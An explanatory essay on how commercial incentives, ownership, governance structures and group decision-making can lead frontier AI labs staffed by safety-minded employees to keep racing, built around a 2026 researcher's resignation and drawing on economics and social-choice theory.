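# How company incentives can make an AI lab of mostly trustworthy people behave irresponsibly, and the argument "if we don't, someone else will"

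## The gap between what lab employees believe and what their companies do

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since at least 2023, current and former employees of these companies have warned that the technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, up to human extinction. The companies have kept building more capable models. One explanation is that their leaders are reckless or insincere. Another is that a company can take risks that most of its own staff would reject, because of how it earns money and makes decisions, who joins and leaves it, and what its rivals are doing.

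### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and "gambling with our lives".

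His complaints about the two companies differed. He thought that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that staff at Anthropic understood the stakes well and carried on because of the competition. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

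Coxon gave up money to leave. Axios' *Scoop*, which drew on an interview with him, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees there must stay for six before they can keep any of the equity that forms part of their pay. He still held equity in OpenAI. In the same interview he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast a competitor, but he worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He was therefore criticizing Anthropic for taking part in the race at all, not for breaking a particular rule. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake, and that he thought private companies should not be deciding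 alone whether to develop such systems.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Other people had resigned from frontier labs with much the same warning, but this time several current employees publicly backed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied the same night that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

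Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that this could happen within a few years. Nolan reports that Marks said the companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected further posts, in which Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called the worry common among her peers, and Jason Wolfe at OpenAI declined to estimate the chance of extinction but described the pace of development as terrifying.

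Marks also said, in the wording of Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the labs' leaders are at least as worried as their engineers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN five days after the resignation that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, as paddo records, and in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) he said, "We need to slow down." Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the passage. By then OpenAI had started training a new model, on August 28, which it described to reporters as significantly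 more powerful than the best one it had released. This doesn't flatly contradict Pachocki, who objected to the pace and not to the next model, but the training run began within two weeks of his warning.

Some critics doubt that the worry is sincere. Axios reports their charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the leading companies. Sebastian Benthall, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), makes the related point that the warnings returned just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Coxon's forfeited equity is some evidence that his own worry is sincere, though it would be stronger evidence if he held no OpenAI shares. Statements from people who stayed are weaker evidence. Drake Thomas, at Anthropic, wrote that he would give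 up all his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. Nobody had offered him that trade, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would make it once the share sale had made them rich.

A sincere claim can also be wrong, and so can a popular one. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one that Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to a true belief as easily as to a false one. The larger audience is therefore no reason to trust Coxon more than Leike, though the agreement of named colleagues who know the work is some reason to.

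### How the companies earn money and who owns them

Frontier labs earn money mostly by selling access to their models. Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant, and businesses pay according to how much they use a model in their own software. Anthropic sells access both directly and through other companies' cloud services, such as Amazon's, according to Reuters. Some labs also sell other products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company needs products like the video generator Sora to "make some money" for its main mission, artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* warns that if the side products come to earn more than the core models, the company will find it hard not to put them first.

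The need for money comes largely from training. To train a new frontier model, a company runs tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it pays for the chips, the electricity, the researchers and many smaller trial runs. Models have tended to improve as developers put more computation into them, so each generation has usually cost more than the one before. The company spends nearly all of this money before the first customer pays anything. If a rival releases a better model a few months later, the company has less time to earn the money back.

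Few companies can cover such sums out of revenue, so they sell stakes. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is publicly traded, as is Meta. Venture capital firms own stakes in several labs at once. Fortune (2024) noted that Marc Andreessen's firm had invested billions of dollars in scores of AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, while Andreessen called regulation of AI "the foundation of a new totalitarianism". When Coxon resigned, both of his former employers were preparing to go public. Nolan cites reports of a valuation that could approach $2 trillion for Anthropic and a target of more than $1 trillion for OpenAI.

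Employees also own shares in their companies. If those shares will be worth a great deal should the company keep its lead, employees have a personal reason to hope that keeping the lead is safe. This does not show that anyone's judgment is biased, but a frontier lab's staff, managers and investors all lose money if it holds back and its rivals do not.

### The puzzle and the vocabulary for it

A company can act in ways that most of its people would not choose. This is hardest to explain in a majority-trustworthy lab, which is a lab where most of the staff would refuse to impose a serious risk on the public for the company's gain if each were asked alone and given the facts. Asking people alone removes the pressure of colleagues and managers, and giving them the facts means they can't plead ignorance. The definition includes "for the company's gain" because an employee could sincerely refuse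 that bargain and still help build a dangerous model, believing that the danger would be greater if her company stopped. On The Next Web's reading, this is roughly the point on which Hubinger and Coxon disagree. They see much the same risk, but only one of them still finds that reasoning good enough to work under.

Such an employee has in mind race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or take less care because others might get ahead. This pressure can exist even if nobody wants the race, as long as each company expects the others to keep going. That expectation can be exaggerated. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which then helped to justify pushing ahead.

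The replacement argument is the claim that going ahead does no harm, or even does good, because "if we don't, someone else will". In a single week, it came up in relation to individual researchers, a company and a country. Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", and he attributed a version of the argument to Anthropic. On the day Coxon resigned, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

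The researcher with her head down tells herself that her own work makes no difference, whereas Anthropic, in Coxon's account, and Bessent both argue that abstaining would make things worse, because whoever took the lead instead would be less careful or more hostile. Their claim needs more evidence, because someone has to show both that another developer would build the same thing at about the same time and that the other developer would handle it worse.

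### Good people, informed people and trustworthy companies

People arguing about AI companies often conflate three claims: that the staff are good people, that the staff are well informed, and that the company is trustworthy. A company is trustworthy, in the sense that matters to the public, if outsiders can rely on it to hold back even when it would lose money or position by doing so. A person can accept one of these claims and deny the next without contradiction.

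Well-meaning employees can be wrong about the risks of their work. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, not that they were callous. In a large company, someone who works on billing or a video product may never see the safety tests of an unreleased model. Employees can also overestimate the danger. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim about extinction "absolutely preposterous" and blames the atmosphere inside the labs. If Hamiel is right, many of Anthropic's researchers are decent people who have talked one another into a false belief.

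A company can be untrustworthy even if its employees are good and well informed, as Coxon's description of Anthropic illustrates. An employee's knowledge affects what the company does only if that employee has some say in the decision. A pretraining researcher who objects to a training run can argue against it or resign, but he cannot cancel it. The executives who can cancel it answer to investors and customers, and they know that a rival may be a few months behind. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, as writing when he left that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

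A company also acts through departments that most of its researchers have nothing to do with. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, responded to the September warnings by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, according to Axios. A researcher at OpenAI could be entirely honest about her fears while other parts of the company did both of these things.

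Conversely, a company whose staff had never thought about extinction might behave very carefully if an inspector could shut it down. Testimony about the character of a lab's staff, flattering or not, is therefore weak evidence of what the lab will do. This applies particularly to Anthropic's reputation. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, and that it has long presented itself as the more responsible company. It recently promised to put safety ahead of speed "when the two are in tension". The test will be whether it keeps that promise when doing so is expensive.

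### Two assumptions

The events of September 2026 do not establish that most lab staff are trustworthy, which remains an assumption. The people who answered Coxon chose to speak, and nobody polled the rest. A letter of July 2026 asking for ways to slow AI development deliberately is a broader sign. More than 1,100 lab employees signed it by one count and more than 1,300 by another, but their companies employ many thousands. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, sorts lab staff into people who go to work because they fear what AI would do without them and people who would simply rather build it than do anything else. The second group may be just as honest as the first, but if somebody asked them alone about a serious risk to the public, they might well say they see none.

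The other assumption is the size of the risk. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate about something that has never happened, and many researchers put the number far lower, some close to zero. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The figure was 10% when the question specified a loss of human control over AI. That outcome is a narrower case of the first and cannot be likelier, so the wording evidently affected the answers. As Nolan reports them, the answers also have no deadline, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers a single decade. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks from AI, but no defensible basis for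 telling the public that extinction within four years is established science. Benthall thinks more mundane harms are far likelier.

The puzzle does not depend on Hubinger's number. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, and most people would refuse to impose that on others for their employer's market share. If the true risk is effectively zero, though, there is much less to explain. Some employees would be unusually frightened, but the labs would otherwise be ordinary technology companies, responsible for ordinary harms.

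## Why a company can gain from a risk that its own staff reject

### Bankruptcy and the end of the world

Vojtěch Kovařík argues in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company in purely financial terms, because either would leave it worth nothing to its owners. A company that followed its financial interest would therefore accept a substantial chance of ending the world to avoid a large enough loss of business. His wider thesis is that a company can act this way even if virtually every employee would prefer that it didn't.

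In Kovařík's example, a company has two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. With option B, the company is certain to lose 20% of its market share. A roughly stands for racing ahead and B for taking things slowly. Kovařík deliberately gives A no benefits and assumes everybody knows this.

Suppose the company is worth 100, and losing a fifth of its market share would reduce its value by a fifth. Under A, it has a 90% chance of staying at 100 and a 10% chance of falling to zero, so its expected value is 90. Under B, it is worth 80. A is therefore better if only the company's own value counts. More generally, if p is the chance of destruction under A and s is the fraction of its value that the company loses under B, A is worth more to the company whenever p is smaller than s. If a company expects caution to ruin it, s is close to 1, and almost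 any risk looks better than slowing down.

The result changes once the calculation includes everyone else. Suppose that everything people value apart from the company is worth 100,000, a thousand times as much as the company. This is a modest figure, since for a company worth $1.5 trillion it comes to less than $200,000 for each person alive. The expected total is then 90,090 under A and 100,080 under B, so B is better by about a hundred times the company's value. The public should tolerate a risk of at most about 0.02% to save the company 20, whereas the company would tolerate up to 20%.

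The gap between those two limits comes from an externality, a harm from a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), applies the idea to individuals. She imagines someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off, and who thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that endangers humanity. This person values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. A 1% risk to that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would hurt them more than that, so they deploy.

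Grace's character would not count as trustworthy in the sense used here, because they impose a serious risk on others for their own gain. Her argument explains how ordinary people could build something dangerous. Kovařík makes the stronger claim that a company could do this even if its people were more trustworthy than Grace's character.

The example leaves out the benefits of real models, which would raise the risk that the public should accept. It also leaves out that executives and shareholders live in the world that option A might destroy, and Kovařík says he is setting aside how real companies behave. Even on money alone, not every owner gains from racing. An investor who keeps 1% of her savings in the company would lose 0.2% of her savings under B, whereas A would put all of them at a 10% risk, so she should want the company to slow down. The only people who gain financially from racing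 are those whose wealth is concentrated in the company, such as its founders, early backers and many of its employees, and they tend to have the most influence over what it does.

### Limited liability

Governments often deal with externalities by making whoever causes a harm pay for it. If a chemical plant has to compensate the people downstream, its owners have a reason to fit a filter. But a court can collect only what the company has. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so the victims can't claim the rest from the owners' houses and savings. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it causes, which means that any damage beyond the amount that bankrupts it costs it nothing more.

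Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 1%, and the disaster would do 100,000 of damage. The measure is worth 9,000 to the public. A company worth 100 can lose only that 100, so the measure is worth only 9 to it. The company would gain by buying the measure for 5 but lose by buying it for 20, even though both prices are far below what the measure is worth to the public.

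Liability deters smaller harms much better than catastrophic ones. Several families have sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm or violence. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay damages in such cases, so it has a strong financial reason to prevent the harm. Insurance could in principle extend this incentive to larger harms, because an insurer that had to cover a disaster would charge for the risk and insist on precautions. But Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The threat of paying damages is therefore weakest for the harms that worry safety-minded staff most.

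### Investors, suppliers and staff with shares

Kovařík first suggests that fiduciary duty, the directors' legal obligation to serve the company and its shareholders, may push a real company towards its financial interest. He isn't sure how this duty applies to an uncertain risk of extinction, and he suspects that the threat of a lawsuit is partly a convenient excuse for not causing trouble. He also mentions selective hiring and the firing of dissenters. A frontier lab's need to keep raising money probably matters more than the legal duty.

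Suppliers of computing power add to the pressure. The company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion in hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic published before selling shares. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Vonk 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). At that rate the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only by growing very quickly or by raising more money, and a long pause would make both harder. Some suppliers, including Amazon and Google, are also shareholders. These two have no votes on ordinary matters, but Anthropic has reason to listen to them because it depends on their data centers.

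Employees have their own financial stake in the company. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The value of the rest still depended on the future share price. The seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but they still have a reason to want one because it would give them more to donate to good causes.

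An OpenAI employee who writes as leogao, replying to Kovařík's post, guessed that many people there, especially senior ones, no longer work for financial gain. He thought they want to accomplish something great in machine learning, like writing code, or want to help shape the future. He also thought that very capable people who care mainly about money tend to leave after a few years. This is one insider's impression, but if it is right, share prices explain less of what employees do. The other motives he lists are also reasons to keep building.

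Stock market listings have made the financial stakes larger and more visible. SpaceX, which pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company, raised $75 billion in June 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) then announced that the banks had used their option to buy more shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June and said it had not decided on the timing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an analyst, Nate Elliott, who thought the company had few other places to find the capital it needed.

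A listed company publishes its results every quarter to investors who expect a return. Vonk points out that Anthropic previously explained its actions in blog posts and research reports, on a schedule it chose. If it delays a model now, the effect on revenue may show up within three months, but any reduction in catastrophic risk will not appear in the accounts.

### Whether only profit-seeking companies can stay at the frontier

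Some critics of the labs conclude that their leaders' good intentions hardly matter. The large technology companies and investors that pay for training want a return, and if they suspected that a lab might shelve a multibillion-dollar model to protect the public, they could fund a less scrupulous rival or build a model themselves. A lab that cares about safety must therefore, they argue, behave like any other profit-seeking company or stop competing. Kovařík argues more mildly that because companies compete and evolve, the most successful ones should be expected to have "adaptations" that help their bottom line, even if nobody planned them.

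Anthropic's listing is evidence against the strict version. The founders wrote to prospective shareholders that the company keeps the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and gave the example of a model initially held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Buyers also learned that their votes would not normally decide anything. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had warned in June that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's duties to the public. Some may have done so, but buyers still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had been asking for.

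However, investors accepted these terms from a company whose quarterly revenue had just grown by about 45%, by Mowshowitz's figures. Nobody knows how patient they would be with a company that was falling behind. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves AI ("closing the loop"), and as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A lab can apparently give up some profit and stay at the frontier, but the evidence does not show that it could give up its position there and still raise the money to return.

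### Structures meant to protect the mission

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. If directors delay a profitable model because it seems dangerous, the balancing requirement gives them a good defence against shareholders who sue. But it doesn't oblige them to delay anything, and only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Directors therefore can't claim that the law makes them put profit first, but the legal form by itself does little to stop them from doing so.

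OpenAI is also controlled by a nonprofit. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's directors, to raise money. In October 2025 it converted the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. So on paper, the Foundation can stop a release and replace the board that wanted it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports doubts from Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who wrote a paper on such arrangements with Idan Reiter. One is that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in most cases they would be overruling themselves. Fried also thinks that if the structure threatened OpenAI's stock market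 listing, the company might ask the state attorneys general who approved it to agree to changes.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It cannot cancel a training run. Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they act mainly through the directors they choose. They have not always used even that power fully. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break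 a tie.

The co-founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. This protects the company from impatient investors as long as at least three of the founders remain in the group that holds the share, but it doesn't protect the company from the founders themselves. If they became convinced that racing was right, the Trust would be the obstacle, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic's employees hold a class of share that lets them vote on a few narrow questions, so they have a small formal say in who controls the company, which is unusual. They could use it to remove bad trustees, or good ones who had blocked a profitable decision.

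Fried prefers Anthropic's design, as it stood before the listing, to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors could dissolve the Trust. He expects trustees who know this to push the company in their direction but not so far that they lose their influence. As a warning, he cites the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its parent company, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's license. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave that licensee the rights permanently. Fried thinks overseers with unlimited formal power are likely to provoke a fight and lose it. But trustees who always back down before investors object would be useless when safety requires a large financial loss, which is the situation they exist for.

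### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's structure was tested in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. The directors said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them, and former directors later testified in court that he had misled them. Gioino writes that safety concerns reportedly played a part. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and no investor could veto the decision.

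Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

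Money is one explanation for the signatures. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt, and the shares would have become nearly worthless if the company had collapsed. This fits the payoffs in Kovařík's example. Money probably does not explain every signature, because OpenAI was growing fast and many of the signers must have been recent hires with little or no equity to sell.

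Other explanations for signing are at least as plausible. The directors gave staff almost no reasons for removing a popular chief executive, and an employee could have signed out of loyalty to him or distrust of them. In the letter, employees complained that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. In the terms of the example, the board was saying that bankruptcy might be better than the alternative, and its employees were appalled. A safety-minded employee might also have signed because the likely alternative was the same people doing the same research inside Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. The letter also listed signatories by name, so once most of a team had signed, anyone who refused would stand apart from their colleagues in the middle of a crisis.

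The number of signatures doesn't show which of these motives the signers had, and it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was a majority-trustworthy lab. Nobody asked the signers privately, and the board had explained so little that they were not well informed. Fried thinks the directors endangered the investors and also "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed and the directors and leading researchers who had worried most about safety eventually left. Other directors, with a clearer explanation and the staff's confidence, might have done better. When Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, neither copied its structure.

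The episode also shows that a company can't always override its employees. For five days OpenAI's staff had more power than its board, because the company was worth little without them and they could all credibly threaten to leave. Microsoft had offered them jobs doing the same work, which made the threat easy to carry out. Employees who wanted their company to slow down would be unlikely to get such an offer. They would have to threaten to leave for less money, or for no job in the field, and each would have to trust that hundreds of others would do the same.

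## How objections and warnings lose force inside a company

### Objecting alone

An employee who objects on her own to a training run has far less power than OpenAI's staff had in November 2023. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Kovařík describes this as a coordination problem, in which employees could get what they want by acting together but none gains by acting alone. Suppose everyone on a team opposes a project, and the company fires anyone who refuses to work on it or moves them to a less relevant job. If the company can replace an objector with someone who complies, she loses her position and the project goes ahead anyway. Each of her colleagues can reason the same way, so the team may build something that none of them wants to build.

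The outcome then depends on what the colleagues expect of one another. Suppose ten engineers understand a training system, and the company could replace three of them without much delay, but not four. An engineer who expects nobody else to refuse has no reason to refuse either. If she expects exactly three others to refuse, she can expect her own refusal to stop the project. The same ten people with the same opinions could therefore either all comply or block the project. An engineer can't tell which to expect unless she knows what the others think, and colleagues who fear for their jobs are slow to tell her.

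Kovařík points out that replacing people also hurts the company. It loses time, and the replacement will be less skilled, since otherwise the company would have hired that person already. He therefore advises employees not to comply with things they oppose, although he thinks the coordination problem is real and hard to solve. Replacing people hurts the company most when few people anywhere can do the job.

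An employee who cares a great deal about the public should also need less assurance that refusing will make a difference than the argument suggests. If a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a refusal with a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping it would save about 80,000 lives in expectation, which most people would consider worth losing a job over. So complying makes sense for her only if she thinks refusing has practically no chance of changing anything, or that she can do more good by staying.

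Firing objectors seems to be rare. Leogao, the OpenAI employee who replied to Kovařík, wrote that people there don't get fired for caring about extinction. He knew of only one arguable case, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's, and called the circumstances complicated. More often, he said, people feel sidelined or unhappy and leave. This weakens the version of the argument that relies on the threat of firing, but the company may still lose its objectors. Kovařík notes that people tend to leave a team of their own accord if it never gets enough resources. Leogao also confirmed that colleagues use the replacement argument to justify their work.

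### Three reviewers and two requirements

An objection can also disappear when nobody is afraid and everyone votes honestly. Suppose a company will release a model only if both its tests for dangerous abilities and its safeguards against misuse are adequate. Three reviewers, Ann, Ben and Cas, consider both.

| | Adequate tests? | Adequate safeguards? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | No |
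| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when everyone is consistent and honest, the outcome can depend on which question the chair puts to a vote. If she holds a vote on each requirement, both pass by two to one and the company releases the model, but if she asks the reviewers whether to release it, they say no by two to one.

A group can vote for each of the claims that support a conclusion even though most of its members reject the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. A majority of judges can find that a contract was valid, and a different majority that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, although most of the judges think the defendant is not liable. In List and Pettit's workplace example, three employees who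 own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim wins by two to one, although all three oppose the sacrifice.

In the workplace, voting claim by claim leads to the purchase of a safety measure that nobody wants to pay for, whereas in Ann's company it leads to the release of a model that most reviewers want to hold back. This way of voting favours whichever action has to meet several requirements at once. Anyone who supports the action must think it meets all of them, so a majority for the action guarantees a majority for each requirement, but each requirement can win a majority even when the action would not. Voting on the requirements separately can therefore make the action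 more likely but never less likely, and a long checklist increases the effect. If there are five requirements and each of five reviewers thinks a different one is unmet, every requirement passes by four to one even though no reviewer favours release.

Changing the voting rule doesn't reliably solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can accept any combination of rational individual opinions, treat all voters alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. For example, among three voters, two may think the tests are adequate, two that the safeguards are adequate, and two that at least one of them is inadequate. A rule that treats all voters alike and all propositions alike must give these three claims the same verdict. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, the group holds that the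 tests are inadequate, that the safeguards are inadequate, and that both are adequate, which is also a contradiction.

Groups can avoid this if they give up deciding every question by simple majority. They can let one person decide, as companies often do, agree that the votes on certain questions settle the rest, or require a larger majority. List and Pettit report that with three linked propositions, as here, the group's judgments can't contradict one another if each needs the support of more than two-thirds of the voters. Neither requirement would then pass in Ann's company. Under this rule the group sometimes reaches no decision, but a company can agree in advance that no decision means no release. The problem also disappears if the reviewers' opinions line up from the most cautious to the least, because the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle.

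Releasing the model may be the right decision. Suppose that each requirement starts with an even chance of being met, and that each reviewer independently judges it correctly 80% of the time. If the reviewers vote two to one that each requirement is met, there is an 80% chance that they are right about each one and a 64% chance that they are right about both. The majority is therefore probably right about the release, but there is a 36% chance that at least one requirement is unmet. The company could accept that risk for a spelling checker, but not for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

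In a frontier lab, executives rather than committees usually make the final decision, so the example applies mainly to the advice they receive. If one group of reviewers approves the tests and another approves the safeguards, an executive sees two approvals and may never learn that most of the reviewers would have waited. List and Pettit show that this can happen, but not that it happens often. A lab can easily prevent it by asking every reviewer whether to go ahead or wait.

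### Measured and unmeasured work

Long before it reviews a release, a company also influences what its staff focus on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employee with several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. In one example, a school pays teachers according to test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they may also stop teaching what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

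In the simplest version of the model, the employee divides her effort between a task that the employer can measure, m, and one that it can't, s. The employer observes x, a noisy measure of m, and pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. The employee's private cost, C, depends only on her total effort, s + m. The employer's benefit, B, depends on both tasks. The best contract maximises

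B(s, m) − C(s + m) − ½rα²σ²

given that the employee will choose s and m to suit herself. The last term is the cost of making her income uncertain, which rises with her dislike of risk, r, and with the amount of noise in the measure, σ².

If the bonus rate α is positive, an hour spent on m increases an employee's pay, while an hour spent on s takes the same effort and adds nothing, so she spends no time on s. If the employer gets no benefit without s, the best bonus rate is zero. Holmström and Milgrom prove that this holds even when the employee doesn't mind risk at all. Their proof relies on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed salary, because they enjoy it up to a point, and will divide that work as the employer asks.

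Suppose an engineer is happy to work eight hours a day, and the value of her work is the hours she spends on new features multiplied by the hours she spends looking for dangerous faults. On a fixed salary, she spends four hours on each, and her work is worth 16. If the company offers a bonus for features, she works nine hours, all of them on features, and her work is worth nothing.

A frontier lab can easily measure usage, revenue and scores on standard tests, but not a disaster that didn't happen because somebody spent a month checking an unlikely failure. Few researchers earn a commission on usage, but Holmström argues in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), that the hope of promotion distorts effort much as a bonus does. Employees want to impress their superiors, and they can see from a performance target how to do it. Similarly, Leogao wrote that people at OpenAI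 get promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company, and that he could understand why. Alignment research gets a large boost if researchers can argue that it makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in the current product. He thinks this is probably why so much of it concerns the current model and not the more powerful systems that might follow.

Holmström thinks BP's pressure on its exploration division for measurable results was likely one of the causes of its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. People under such pressure are tempted to delay repairing a backup system slightly, because the delay seems to carry little risk. His other example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which tracked branch managers' sales daily. Some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The fake accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid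 $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation. These losses gave Wells Fargo a strong reason to correct its targets once it understood them, whereas a lab whose targets endangered mainly outsiders would have less reason to.

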